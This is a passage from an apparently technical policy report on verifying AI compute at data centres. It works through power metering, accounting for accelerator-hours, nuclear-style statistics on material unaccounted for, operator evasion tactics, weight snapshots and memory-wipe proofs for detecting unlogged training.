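The cautious choice is a ratio of 1, but this leaves an honest operator's recomputation unexplained. The agreement could instead set a higher ratio and forbid operators to exceed it. Option B suits inference better than training, because inference normally repeats no operations. Efficient training usually repeats some, so in training option B also conflicts with option A, which assumes highly efficient software.

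The wide variation in *E* is the harder problem. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured values from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, a 25-fold range. Most of that range came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic uses far more energy than 8-bit. But even within 16-bit arithmetic, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two, depending mainly on the values being multiplied.

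An operator's power settings also affect how much energy each operation uses. Ardestani and colleagues projected that lowering a GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would cut its power by 16.7% and its training performance by only 5%, so each operation would use about 12% less energy. The chip's generation can have a larger effect. On ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, Zand and colleagues got 17.3 images per joule from a B200 and 7.6 from a B300.

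Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how much hidden computation these variations could conceal from an inspector with a perfect power meter who knows which number format the declared work used. They express it as a fraction of what the machine could compute in the same period at peak speed in the declared format:

| What the inspector has | Hidden computation that power can't rule out |
|---|---|
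| Power readings and the declared number format | At least 0.41, at most 1.16 |
| The same, and knows that hidden work would use 16-bit numbers | At most 0.66 |
| Also re-runs the declared work and observes the chip's clock and memory use | At most 0.34 |
| All further conditions met | At most 0.059 |

The researchers demonstrated 0.41 on real hardware and calculated the upper limits. A value above 1 is possible because hidden work in 8-bit numbers can run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit work. The limit of 0.34 also assumes that the inspector's hardware differs only slightly from the operator's. Re-running the declared work would barely help without a reading of the clock, and no method of reading the clock independently is ready for use. To reach 0.059, the inspector must also know that the accelerator was warmed up and that any hidden work resembled one of two language-model workloads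 the researchers measured.

These results come from single A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues do not extend them to a whole site. If they applied to the invented site, 0.41 of its peak output for a month would be 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations, about 250 times the monthly allowance. Even 0.059 would be 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about 36 times the allowance. Power is therefore good evidence of whether a chip was working, but only weak evidence of how much it computed.

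### Option C: physical patterns

In option C, the inspector again counts active hours but accepts only those that look right:

hours explained = active hours whose physical pattern matches a verified job

The pattern may be in how the machine's power draw changes over time, or in how the amount of data entering and leaving it does. Large training runs produce a strong pattern because thousands of accelerators compute together and then pause together to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), a design for rack power supplies, includes measurements in which an H100's power drops by about 80% within milliseconds when such an exchange begins. The inspector can find the expected pattern by running the same program on similar hardware of her own or by deriving it from a model of the workload.

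Readings logged every few seconds don't show changes that fast, and even ten readings a second would miss many of them. EasyRider puts batteries in the rack to spread a sudden change in power over thirty seconds or more, so the inspector's meter has to go between the batteries and the accelerators. A meter on the grid side of the batteries would still record roughly the right energy over a day, but it would lose the pattern of fast changes.

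Baker and colleagues worry that an operator might compress a job into fewer hours while keeping its expected pattern, and they suggest testing whether this is possible. Software that classifies workloads from telemetry can be accurate on ordinary jobs, but Kimpson and colleagues note that it becomes less accurate when someone disguises the work. Option C is still useful alongside option A because, if engineers find a way to train faster than the inspector assumed, the change may show up as an unfamiliar pattern even though the hours add up.

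### Honest work that resembles undeclared work

Some legitimate activity is also heavy computing, such as burn-in, the full-load testing of new nodes. Linpack brings an H100 to about 695 of its 700 watts, so average power readings for a burn-in and a training run can be similar.

Short tests also add up. If the operator runs a five-minute full-load check on every accelerator each night, the checks take 25,000 active hours over the month, nearly as many as the whole allowance. But the same test program runs every time, so an inspector can run it herself, record how long it takes and what pattern it leaves, and compare the results with the nightly checks. If those checks lasted seven minutes instead of five, they would use an extra 10,000 hours over the month.

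Filler computation is harder to deal with. When a large training job pauses to exchange data, the site's power demand drops suddenly, then jumps back. Swings of many megawatts can destabilise the electricity grid and damage equipment. One remedy is filler, which is pointless arithmetic that the accelerators run during the pauses. Ardestani and colleagues describe a filler program at Meta that draws nearly 800 watts per GB200, which would be 66 megawatts if all 83,000 ran it at once. The program runs all the time but backs off when it detects that training needs the same circuits. It slowed training by less than 3% and removed the swings. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of power systems for AI data centres, treats this kind of software control as a supplement to other equipment, because software reacts too slowly to handle a grid fault. Inspectors may therefore find both filler and batteries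 at the same site.

Filler affects each kind of account differently:

- **Active hours.** Engineers switch Meta's filler on with a single setting in the training job, so its activity should fall within that job's logged hours. It can still raise the active total. The researcher's job from earlier spent three hours waiting on 256 accelerators, and filler running throughout would turn those 768 inactive hours into active ones.
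- **Operations.** The chip really performs the filler's arithmetic, so counters and power readings both include it. The declared training does not, and option B would leave it unexplained.
- **Patterns.** Filler exists to flatten the power swings that option C relies on.

Memory use distinguishes Meta's filler from real training. The filler works only on data held in the chip's registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic units, while real training also uses the main memory. When the filler runs alone, the arithmetic counters should therefore be high and the memory counters close to zero. But the operator controls those counters, so inspectors should also get the filler's code, a record of which jobs used it, and a chance to measure it on an otherwise empty node.

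### False content in a logged job

Every hour of a job can match the log even when the job does something other than what the operator declared. The declared program may finish early and leave time for another, or the job may be training when the operator declared it as inference.

The most useful check is to re-run part of the job. Suppose the inspector repeats one ten-thousandth of the declared training on 256 accelerators of the same type. At 40% utilization this would take 82 minutes, in line with the 3.51 million hours in the log. If it takes 66 minutes, the software achieves 50%, and the operator has to explain where the other 0.70 million hours went. The explanation may be honest, since a run on thousands of accelerators spends more time exchanging data than one on 256, and crashes force it to repeat work. The operator's records of the run's progress should show both.

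Baker and colleagues list other ways to check the declared number of operations. An inspector can calculate it from the model, data and code, or measure it with profiling software or hardware counters while re-running part of the job. Both methods require access to material that companies guard closely, so Baker and colleagues would confine the analysis to secure computers that both sides have inspected. But the re-run shows only that the declared program gives the declared result at a certain speed. To find a second program that ran alongside it, inspectors need the power and network records from the original run, or a direct test of the accelerator's memory while the job is running.

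### The Lucid testbed

Most of these methods have not yet been tested against someone trying to defeat them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to run such tests on two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The operator supplies a signed job manifest, which states what the machines are supposed to be doing. A separate computer inside the cluster compares the manifest with signed power readings, network measurements and proofs from the chips of which model they have loaded. It then issues a receipt linked to the previous one by a hash.

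The institute's own team will try to break the system, including its power readings. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and both parties will agree before testing on how to publish the results, including failures. The announcement reports no results.

One of the project's targets is to estimate an H100's computation from its power draw to within 10%. An error of 10% on the 5 × 10²⁴ operations declared at the invented site would be 5 × 10²³ operations, or 12 times the monthly allowance. The target is also for known benchmarks, and an operator could make the error larger by choosing a workload that distorts the estimate. Lucid states that the system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to a hundred thousand accelerators.

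## Reconciling machines, logs and measurements

Meters measure activity more reliably than computation, so an inspector does best to account for the site's accelerators in active hours. She already has the inventory, every manager's logs and handover records, and the power readings. She now has to match them and list every hour of every accelerator that they don't explain. A computer can do most of this, but judging how much of the list is only measurement error is harder.

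### Building the account

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the period and the clocks. The inspector sets an exact start and end in one time zone, cuts off every job at those edges, and corrects any clock that runs fast or slow.
2. List every accelerator installed at any time in the period, with the dates it arrived and left.
3. Divide each accelerator's time into intervals, starting a new one whenever its manager, job or activity changes.
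4. Attach to each interval the responsible manager, any logged job, any documented non-job work such as a hardware test, and the measured activity.
5. Sort the intervals in which these records disagree.

Starting a new interval at each change is safer than using whole hours. If a job ends at 14:20 and unlogged work begins at 14:30, an hourly record puts both in the same hour, and the job seems to explain all the activity in that hour. One-minute intervals would also work, and would give the hypothetical site 432 million rows a month, which an ordinary database can hold.

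One accelerator's record for day 9 might look like this:

| Interval | Manager | Job or ticket | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–06:30 | Slurm | Job 5120 | Active | Matched |
| 06:30–07:10 | Slurm | Job 5120 | Inactive | Logged but idle |
| 07:10–09:00 | Slurm | None | Inactive | Idle |
| 09:00–11:00 | Slurm (drained) | Memory test | Active | Documented |
| 11:00–16:00 | Slurm (drained) | None | Active | Unexplained |
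| 16:00–18:00 | None | None | Inactive | No manager |
| 18:00–24:00 | Kubernetes | Training pod | Active | Matched |

The five hours after the memory test are the most serious entry, because the accelerator was busy and nobody has explained why. The two hours without a manager are a gap in the handover record. The 40 idle minutes inside job 5120 are probably harmless, since jobs often wait for data. Two other mismatches are common. Two jobs may hold the same accelerator at once, in which case one of them may be a runaway job. A reading may also be missing, in which case the inspector should mark the interval as unknown, not idle.

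A server's power meter covers eight accelerators, so the inspector may have to work out how many were busy. At the power levels Vercellino and colleagues measured for the H100, eight busy accelerators draw about 5,560 watts, while two busy and six idle ones draw about 1,825. If the log lists a job on two accelerators but the server draws power for eight, the other six are doing work outside that job. Light work is harder to identify, because four half-busy accelerators can draw as much as two or three busy ones.

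### The coverage and activity checks

The finished account allows two checks. The coverage check requires a responsible manager for every hour an accelerator is installed, so each accelerator's managed intervals must add up to its installed hours, with no gaps and no overlaps except where one system runs inside another. This check doesn't use meter readings, so the hours should match exactly.

The activity check requires every active hour to have an explanation. In totals, the unexplained hours are

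*U* = *A* − *J* − *D*

where *A* is active hours, *J* is hours in logged jobs and *D* is hours of documented non-job work. *J* includes the logs of every manager on the register, not only the declared scheduler's.

A site can pass one check and fail the other. If a technician runs an unlogged program on a drained node, the node still passes the coverage check because it has a manager all month. An unregistered node that stays switched off fails the coverage check but adds nothing to *U*.

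### One month at the invented site

Take a month slightly busier than the one in Slurm's utilization report:

| | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Installed | 7,200,000 |
| Active (*A*) | 6,552,000 |
| In logged jobs (*J*) | 6,336,000 |
| In documented non-job work (*D*) | 144,000 |
| Unexplained (*U*) | 72,000 |

The unexplained hours are 1% of the installed hours and about two and a half times the monthly allowance of 29,000. Once the inspector looks at which accelerators they belong to, they fall into two groups:

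- The ten unregistered nodes ran all month, which accounts for 57,600 hours.
- Another 25 nodes were in the maintenance partition, where Slurm gives them no normal jobs. They were busy for 72 hours without a ticket, which makes 25 × 8 × 72 = 14,400 hours.

The coverage check finds the first group before anyone reads a meter, because those nodes have no manager. It can't find the second group because Slurm lists those nodes as under maintenance, so only the activity check shows that they were working.

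### Why totals are not enough

The balance above treats every logged hour as active. Suppose instead that jobs spent 2% of their logged hours, or 126,720, waiting for data or recovering from crashes. Active hours fall to 6,425,280, and the balance becomes

6,425,280 − 6,336,000 − 144,000 = −54,720.

The site now seems to have more explanations than activity, although the ten unregistered nodes and the 25 maintenance nodes did exactly what they did before. The reason is that the totals net two different things against each other. As long as no hour counts as both a job and documented work,

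*A* − *J* − *D* = (active hours with no explanation) − (explained hours with no activity).

Here the difference is 72,000 − 126,720. If only 1.14% of the logged hours are idle, the two terms cancel and the gap disappears. Real jobs can be idle much more than that. At the 61% activity rate that Lei and colleagues found, the logged jobs would include about 2.5 million idle hours, enough to hide a third of the site running unlogged all month.

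So the inspector has to match the records for each accelerator and each interval, and count only the active hours that no record for that accelerator and interval explains. Idle time in job 5120 on one node then can't offset activity on another. Matching also limits the damage from false entries. A runaway job with 122,880 false hours would cancel the whole gap if the inspector compared only totals, but with matching it can hide only work on its own 32 nodes during the hours it stayed open.

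The consistency check in Avellar and Grunewald's cloud audits has the same weakness, because equal and opposite errors for one customer would cancel out.

Matching also makes the accuracy of the measurements less critical. If a meter misreads an hour that belongs to a logged job, the job explains that hour whatever the meter shows. Misreadings matter only in hours that neither a job nor documented work covers. The invented site had 720,000 such hours, of which 72,000 were active and 648,000 were idle.

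### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience in deciding whether a remainder like this means anything. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, defines "material unaccounted for", or MUF, as the amount that the books say should be present minus the amount that a physical inventory finds:

MUF = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. The books then show 120 kilograms. If staff measure 119.2, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.8 kilograms. Someone may have stolen it, or it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

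The IAEA treats countable items differently from loose material. In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and a nonzero figure points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, some MUF is normal because every measurement has an error. The inspector therefore compares the MUF with its standard error, the typical size of the combined measurement errors.

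The coverage check is like accounting for the fuel assemblies in the store. Machines and calendar hours can be counted, so an unmanaged node needs an explanation no matter how precise the meters are. The activity check is more like accounting for material at the plant, because clock errors and borderline readings will leave some hours unexplained even when the operator is honest.

Those errors don't average to zero, because the number of unexplained hours in a matched account can't go below zero, and an idle accelerator that looks active adds to it. The inspector should therefore measure how often this happens on machines she knows to be idle, subtract the expected number of false hours from the unexplained total, and then test what remains.

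For the invented site, we assume that this remainder has a standard error of 36,000 hours, which is 5% of the 720,000 unexplained hours, or 0.5% of installed hours. Nobody has measured the real figure for a data centre. For comparison, the IAEA's list of expected uncertainties, which dates from the 1970s, gives 0.2% for closing the material balance at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% at a plutonium fuel plant and 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel.

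An agreement on AI would need its own evidence of how uncertain its measurements are. According to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), the agency bases its estimates on more than 30 years of cases in which an operator and an inspector measured the same material. Data centre inspectors could start collecting similar evidence by putting their own meters next to the operator's on a sample of servers.

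### Where to set the alarm

The inspector has to choose a false alarm probability, which is how often she is willing to suspect an honest operator. The IAEA put the usual value at 5% or less in the 2001 edition of its glossary, and gives 1% as an example in the 2022 edition.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, they exceed 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time, which puts the alarm threshold at 1.645 × 36,000 ≈ 59,200 hours. A true gap of 72,000 hours is above the threshold, but measurement error can push the observed gap below it, so the inspector catches a gap of this size only about 64% of the time. For the inspector to catch a gap 95% of the time, its true size must be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold, or about 118,400 hours.

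| False alarm probability | Alarm | Chance of catching 72,000 hours | Gap caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59,200 | 64% | 118,400 |
| 1% | 83,700 | 37% | 143,000 |

If ten honest sites are tested monthly, a 5% chance of a false alarm per test produces about six false alarms a year, while a 1% chance produces about one. Each alarm takes up the operator's time and may embarrass a government, so the choice of rate is partly political.

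Neither setting comes close to the monthly allowance. At a 5% false alarm probability, a gap of exactly 29,000 hours sets off the alarm one month in five. To catch it 95% of the time, the inspector would need a standard error as low as about 8,800 hours, or 0.12% of the site's installed hours.

Large nuclear plants have the same difficulty. The IAEA sets eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. If a plant separates 800 kilograms between inventories, a standard error of 1% is eight kilograms.

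These figures apply when the gap consists of short or faint bursts across the site, none of which stands out. The 25 maintenance nodes do stand out, because their 200 accelerators all ran hard for the same three days, which metering error cannot explain. Yet if the inspector had already accounted for the unregistered nodes, the remaining 14,400 hours would trigger the alarm only about 11% of the time. She should therefore investigate any such block regardless of the site's total, and use the statistical test for the scattered hours that remain.

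According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Statistical evaluation of material unaccounted for* (1974), certain nuclear licensees had to file a report if a MUF exceeded both its statistical limit of error and a set minimum quantity. They also had to give the probable reasons and say what they were doing about it. An agreement on AI could use the same two conditions, so that very precise meters would not lead to an inquiry over a few hundred hours. At the invented site, the minimum size would rarely matter, because the alarm is already set at twice the allowance.

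### Random errors and constant bias

An inspector can also add up a year's monthly results. How much this helps depends on whether the errors change from month to month.

If the monthly errors are independent, high and low readings partly cancel. The standard error for twelve months is then 36,000 × √12 ≈ 125,000 hours, and the inspector catches a gap of about 410,000 hours 95% of the time. This is about 34,000 hours a month, compared with 118,400 for a single month's test.

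If the error is the same every month, the monthly errors add up instead of cancelling. For example, a cut-off that wrongly counts a certain background program as real work will do so every month. Over a year, the standard error grows to 36,000 × 12 = 432,000 hours, and the detectable gap to about 1.42 million hours. Relative to the length of the period, the detectable gap is then no smaller for a year of data than for one month.

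Real errors are a mixture. If *r* is the random part of the monthly standard error and *b* is the constant part, the standard error after *n* months is

√(*n* × *r*² + *n*² × *b*²).

The constant part of the error grows faster, so over time it limits how small a gap can be detected. Suppose it contributes only 10,000 of the 36,000 hours. Over one month, that is 8% of the variance (the square of the standard error). Over a year, it is half the variance, and it raises the detectable gap from 410,000 to about 560,000 hours.

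The effect is larger for an operator with ten sites. The limit of 10²⁵ undeclared operations a year, with a buffer of one half, allows 3.5 million hidden hours across all ten.

| Errors | Detectable in a year at one site | Detectable in a year at ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| Independent between months and sites | 410,000 | 1.3 million |
| Constant at each site, independent between sites | 1.42 million | 4.5 million |
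| Constant and identical at every site | 1.42 million | 14.2 million |

If the errors were independent, the inspectors could comfortably enforce the limit, though not the allowance at any one site in any one month. If every site used the same model of meter with the same fault, 14.2 million hours could go unnoticed. At 40% utilization, that is 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the limit.

Reducing bias should come before buying more precise meters. The IAEA notes that repeating a measurement does not reduce a systematic error, but measuring a known standard can reveal it. At a data centre, the standard could be a node that runs a known program for a known number of hours. Any correction based on this measurement will be imperfect, so some error will remain in the accounts.

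Recalibrating every month, with different reference equipment each time, would make part of that constant error vary from month to month. The IAEA similarly treats systematic errors that last for less than the whole period of analysis as random variables. Using meters from several manufacturers would make part of the error vary between sites.

### Small gaps every month

An operator who knows the alarm threshold may try to stay below it every month. The IAEA calls the nuclear version protracted diversion, in which small removals add up to a significant quantity, unlike abrupt diversion, in which most or all of the material is taken at once. To detect slow losses, the agency also evaluates the sum of the MUF over several periods.

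A plain sum has two drawbacks. If the inspector tests it every month at the same 5% level, a false alarm can occur twelve times a year. And a few results that happen to be low during several years of honest operation can mask a gap that starts later.

Sequential tests are designed for data that arrive over time. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compared several of them for nuclear plants, judging each by how long it took to detect a loss and how likely it was to catch an abrupt one. One of these, Page's test, is simple enough to do by hand. Each month, the inspector subtracts a fixed amount from the unexplained hours and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero so that good months can't offset later excesses. If it rises above a set limit, she raises the alarm.

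For the invented site, she might subtract 18,000 hours a month and set the limit at 144,000. If the operator hides 50,000 hours a month and the measurements are exact, the total grows by 32,000 each month and passes the limit in the fifth, although no single month would have reached the 59,200-hour alarm.

With random errors, an honest site would set off this test about once in 28 years. A test of each month alone has the same false alarm rate if the alarm stands at 99,000 hours. The two then compare as follows:

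| Hidden hours each month | Average months to alarm, each month alone | Average months to alarm, Page's test |
|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 39 | 12 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 5 |
| 72,000 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 144,000 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Page's test is much faster for small, steady gaps and slightly slower for large ones. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* states that no test can be both the most sensitive and the quickest. An inspector can run both tests side by side, but this causes a few more false alarms.

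Shorter accounting periods make sudden gaps easier to detect. In what the IAEA calls near real time accountancy, the operator supplies inventory data almost as they arise, so inspectors can close the balance more often than once a year. Job logs and meter readings are already electronic, so a data centre could close its accounts every day. If daily errors are independent, the standard error for one day is about 6,600 hours. With the alarm set to give an honest site a 5% chance of a false alarm in a month, the inspector would detect 30,000 hours hidden in a single day 95% of the time. A check of the monthly total would reach the same detection rate only if at least 118,400 hours were hidden.

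None of these tests can overcome a constant bias in the meters, however many months of data they use. If the meters miss 36,000 active hours every month, an operator who hides 36,000 hours a month produces the same results as an honest operator with perfect meters.

### False records

The operator could also falsify its records instead of relying on measurement error to cover the gap. The IAEA warns that an operator can use unverified entries, such as discarded waste, as "MUF tuners" to bring the MUF to any figure it likes. Documented non-job work could serve the same purpose. At 144,000 hours, it is already five times the monthly allowance, and false repair tickets for another 72,000 hours would reduce the unexplained hours to zero. The inspector's corrections for clock errors and runaway jobs carry a similar risk, so each needs evidence and an entry in the accounts.

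If the activity readings come from the operator, they may be false too. Nuclear inspectors measure a random sample themselves, scale up the difference from the operator's figures, and adjust the material unaccounted for (MUF) by that amount. Suppose the operator's readings leave 10,000 hours unexplained. The inspector puts her own meters on a random 125 of the 1,250 servers and finds 3,000 active hours missing from the operator's readings. Scaled up to the whole site, that is 30,000 hours, which raises the unexplained total to 40,000.

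A test that uses that adjustment is not always the best one. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* examined a sequence of balances in which an operator might falsify its data consistently. The test with the best overall chance of detection weighted the MUF and the differences between operator and inspector separately, according to how variable each was. In a data centre, a small sample of inspector's meters should therefore count for less than a large one, because scaling up the small sample multiplies its errors.

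### Hours that nobody can recount

Baker and colleagues consider computing easier to account for than data or algorithms, because AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space. But the inspector is accounting for the chips' time, which she can't measure again later the way she can reweigh a drum of plutonium. If she doubts whether an accelerator was idle at 11:00 on day 9, she can't go back and measure it, because an unused accelerator-hour leaves nothing behind to count.

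A data centre carries no stock of hours from one month to the next, so an error in March stays in the yearly sum. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, one period's ending inventory is the next period's beginning inventory. If staff overstate it by a kilogram, the first period's MUF is a kilogram too low and the second's is a kilogram too high, so the error cancels when the two are added.

A single failed meter can therefore use up nearly all of the allowance. If the only meter on one rack of 40 accelerators fails for a month, 28,800 accelerator-hours have no reading. The inspector can't assume that the rack was idle, and the operator may have no way to prove that it was. A second meter higher up the power supply would help. If each level of metering failed 1% of the time, independently of the other, the site would lack any reading for only about 720 accelerator-hours a month. A shared fault,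 such as a crash of the computer that stores both sets of readings, would still leave the site with neither, so the two sets need separate storage.

Another remedy is to reduce the number of hours that need a reading. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes accountancy as the fundamental safeguards measure, with containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, as important complements. An inspector could likewise disconnect spare nodes and seal their power sockets. If the seal is intact and the node has stayed in place, she knows the node did no work.

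Suppose the operator can spare 50 nodes for the whole month. Sealing them removes 288,000 of the 720,000 unexplained hours. If the standard error shrinks in proportion, it falls from 36,000 to 21,600 hours, and the chance of catching a scattered gap of 72,000 hours rises from 64% to about 95%. The operator would have to keep its spare capacity in one place, not spread over thousands of short pauses between jobs, and could not use those nodes until an inspector removed the seals.

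## Testing directly for unlogged work

While an unlogged job trains a model, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are in the accelerators' memory. Afterwards somebody has to store the finished weights or send them out of the building. Inspectors can test for this directly by sampling the memory's contents, making the operator overwrite them, or checking what leaves over the network. None of these tests depends on accounting for accelerator-hours, so a false repair ticket doesn't defeat them. However, most of them exist only as designs or small prototypes.

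### Snapshots of model weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that accelerators occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on. At random moments, the accelerator's firmware briefly stops the chip, copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage, and computes a hash of the copy. The hash goes into memory that only the firmware can write to, or to a server that the inspector trusts. The timing has to be random, because an operator who knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights just before it.

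Inspectors later choose chips at random from their inventory, read the saved hashes and examine the chips for tampering. For each hash, the operator has to identify the declared training run that produced the hashed weights. If a hash came from an unlogged run, no declared run will match it, so one such chip is enough to expose the run.

The number of chips to check depends on how many the hidden run used and how often chips save snapshots:

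checks = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *h* × (1 − e^(−*f* × *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of detection the inspector wants, *h* is the hidden run's share of all the chips, *f* is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day, and *t* is the number of days of hidden work that the check covers. Shavit's example uses one snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip that works on a hidden run for 30 days has a 95% chance of saving at least one. For a 90% chance of detection at the invented site, the formula gives:

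| Hidden work | Accelerators involved | Chance that each saved a snapshot | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations over a year | 317 | 95% in any month | 76 over the year |
| Ten unregistered nodes for a month | 80 | 95% | about 300 |
| 25 maintenance nodes for three days | 200 | 26% | about 440 |
| The monthly allowance, used steadily | 40 | 95% | about 600 |

The first row assumes, as Shavit does, that every chip runs at its full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips are slower in practice, so the run would need more of them and be easier to catch.

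Shavit also estimated how many chip inspections would be needed worldwide. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching any run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

Those figures are for enforcing a limit on the size of training runs. They guarantee detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, because weights saved before a run passes the limit aren't evidence of a violation. Inspectors checking whether logs are complete don't have this problem, because any snapshot that doesn't belong to a declared run is evidence of unlogged work. This check requires the operator to keep records of every training run, however small.

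The scheme depends heavily on the firmware. Chips would have to reject any firmware that lacks the snapshot function, and hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 may not be able to. An operator with unlimited physical access can defeat such protections, so Shavit wants inspectors to look for physical damage. Accelerators also run other programs, such as climate models, and there is no simple way to distinguish these from training in firmware. He would therefore exempt some chips from snapshots, but those chips would be the obvious place to run unlogged work.

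### Matching a snapshot to a declared run

To explain a snapshot, the operator hands over a training transcript, which contains the run's settings, its data in order, and copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between each pair, and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the second checkpoint. She has to accept a close match because rounding differences in the hardware make repetitions of the same training diverge.

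Researchers have found ways to forge transcripts that pass such checks. One defence is to make the operator submit a hash of the settings and data before training starts, when nobody can know which weights the chips will save. This doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, so much of the data doesn't exist before training starts. Another defence is to require every run to start from random weights produced by a known generator. An operator then can't present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended.

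Baker and colleagues extended this approach by distinguishing two properties of a declaration. Re-running samples shows that a declaration is faithful, meaning that the declared program gives the declared result. To show that it is also unique, meaning that no other declaration would fit, it has to meet further conditions, such as a verifiably random data order. They think it is unclear which conditions would be enough.

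Baker and colleagues give the example of a "glueing" attack, a forgery that could hide an unlogged run inside a declared one. The operator presents pieces of different runs as consecutive parts of a single run, so only the joins are wrong. If two of a transcript's 1,000 segments contain joins, an inspector who repeats 50 segments at random has about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the two. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer tests that take little compute, which the inspector can apply to every segment.

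Newer designs check smaller units than whole segments. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a system for fine-tuning that commits to the intermediate results at the boundaries between blocks of the model, then re-runs randomly chosen blocks on trusted hardware. The system slows training by 11 to 36%. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it stores 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would require roughly 90 to 150 terabytes.

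Petrie and Aarne propose running the check on a separate security processor beside the accelerator. The operator declares each step of the computation, and during the job the security processor reads parts of the accelerator's memory and recomputes a sample of the output values. This could catch a program that departs from its declaration while it is still running. Petrie and Aarne leave open how far the security processor could trust the memory contents that the accelerator returns over the server's internal connection.

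### Proof of secure erasure

Memory also offers a test that needs no trusted firmware. If an inspector can make the operator fill all of a machine's memory with data she has chosen, there is no room left for a hidden model. Computer scientists call the procedure a proof of secure erasure. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments by an engineering company that is adapting it to AI servers. It works as follows:

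1. The inspector sends the machine a short random number, the seed.
2. From the seed, the machine calculates a long series of values and writes one into every location. Each value is a hash of earlier values, so nobody can produce it without first producing the values it depends on.
3. The inspector asks for the values at random locations.
4. The machine has to answer by a deadline that leaves enough time to read a stored value but too little to calculate a missing one.

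The inspector calculates only the parts of the series she intends to ask about, so she doesn't have to store a copy of everything. She can do this calculation in advance.

The test is secure if rebuilding a missing value takes more hashes than a cheater can compute before the deadline. Amodo Design assumed a deadline of one millisecond. Its processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in a millisecond. The series was built so that rebuilding any value the inspector might ask for takes at least 65,536 hashes, or 1.6 milliseconds.

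A processor only 1.6 times as fast would meet the deadline, so the inspector should base the requirement on the fastest processor the operator could plausibly connect. She could also shorten the deadline, since equipment in a modern data centre responds in well under a millisecond. To stop the operator from cheating by using a graphics processor to help the main processor, Amodo Design uses a different hash function for each, chosen to run well on that type of chip.

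### How long a wipe takes

Many of the values in the series are too easy to rebuild, so the machine must calculate and then discard them. In one configuration, filling 130 gibibytes required more than 2,000 hashes per stored value and would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into small pieces, each with its own series, greatly reduces the work. The inspector could instead send the fill over the network, but at 400 gigabits a second, sending the 500 terabytes for a full rack would take two to three hours.

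Amodo Design estimates that wiping a GB200 compute tray, one of the servers in a rack of Nvidia's newer accelerators, would take about 43 minutes without its disks and over 24 hours with them. Both figures are extrapolations, because nobody has wiped such a tray. The first scales up measurements on a smaller server with an H200 accelerator. The second scales up a test on a single one-terabyte disk, which was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full. The company demonstrated the basic procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory, as well as an attached disk. It has corrected its published times once, because the first version left out part of the security requirement.

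If the invented site's nodes took as long as that tray, wiping all 10,000 accelerators, excluding disks, would use about 7,100 accelerator-hours. Four such wipes a month would use 28,500 accelerator-hours, about 0.4% of the site's capacity. A single wipe that included the disks would use 240,000. An obvious remedy is to keep the disks in separate machines, and Amodo Design plans to study which data-centre layouts would allow this.

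The site has to wipe everything at once, because otherwise the operator could move hidden data to a node that had already passed. Each machine also has to leave some memory unwiped for the operating system and drivers it needs to run the test. Amodo Design hopes to reduce this to less than one gibibyte, but one gibibyte per node would total 1.3 terabytes at the invented site. In principle, that could hold the weights of a model with more than 600 billion parameters, at two bytes each. Network switches also have memory that could hold hidden data.

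### What can happen between wipes

Wiping the machines on Sunday night removes whatever a hidden run had stored on them, but it is no evidence about what they ran on Saturday. If an unlogged job had already finished and sent its results elsewhere, the wipe would not remove those results.

Regular wipes can still limit the size of a hidden run, because a run can't continue over many months unless the operator saves its state. With weekly wipes and no way to save that state elsewhere, a run on the ten unregistered nodes would have to start again after 13,440 accelerator-hours. At 40% utilization, that is 1.9 × 10²² operations, well below the fine-tuning limit that Scher and colleagues proposed. However, the inspectors would have to know about those nodes to wipe them.

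### Showing that an accelerator is idle

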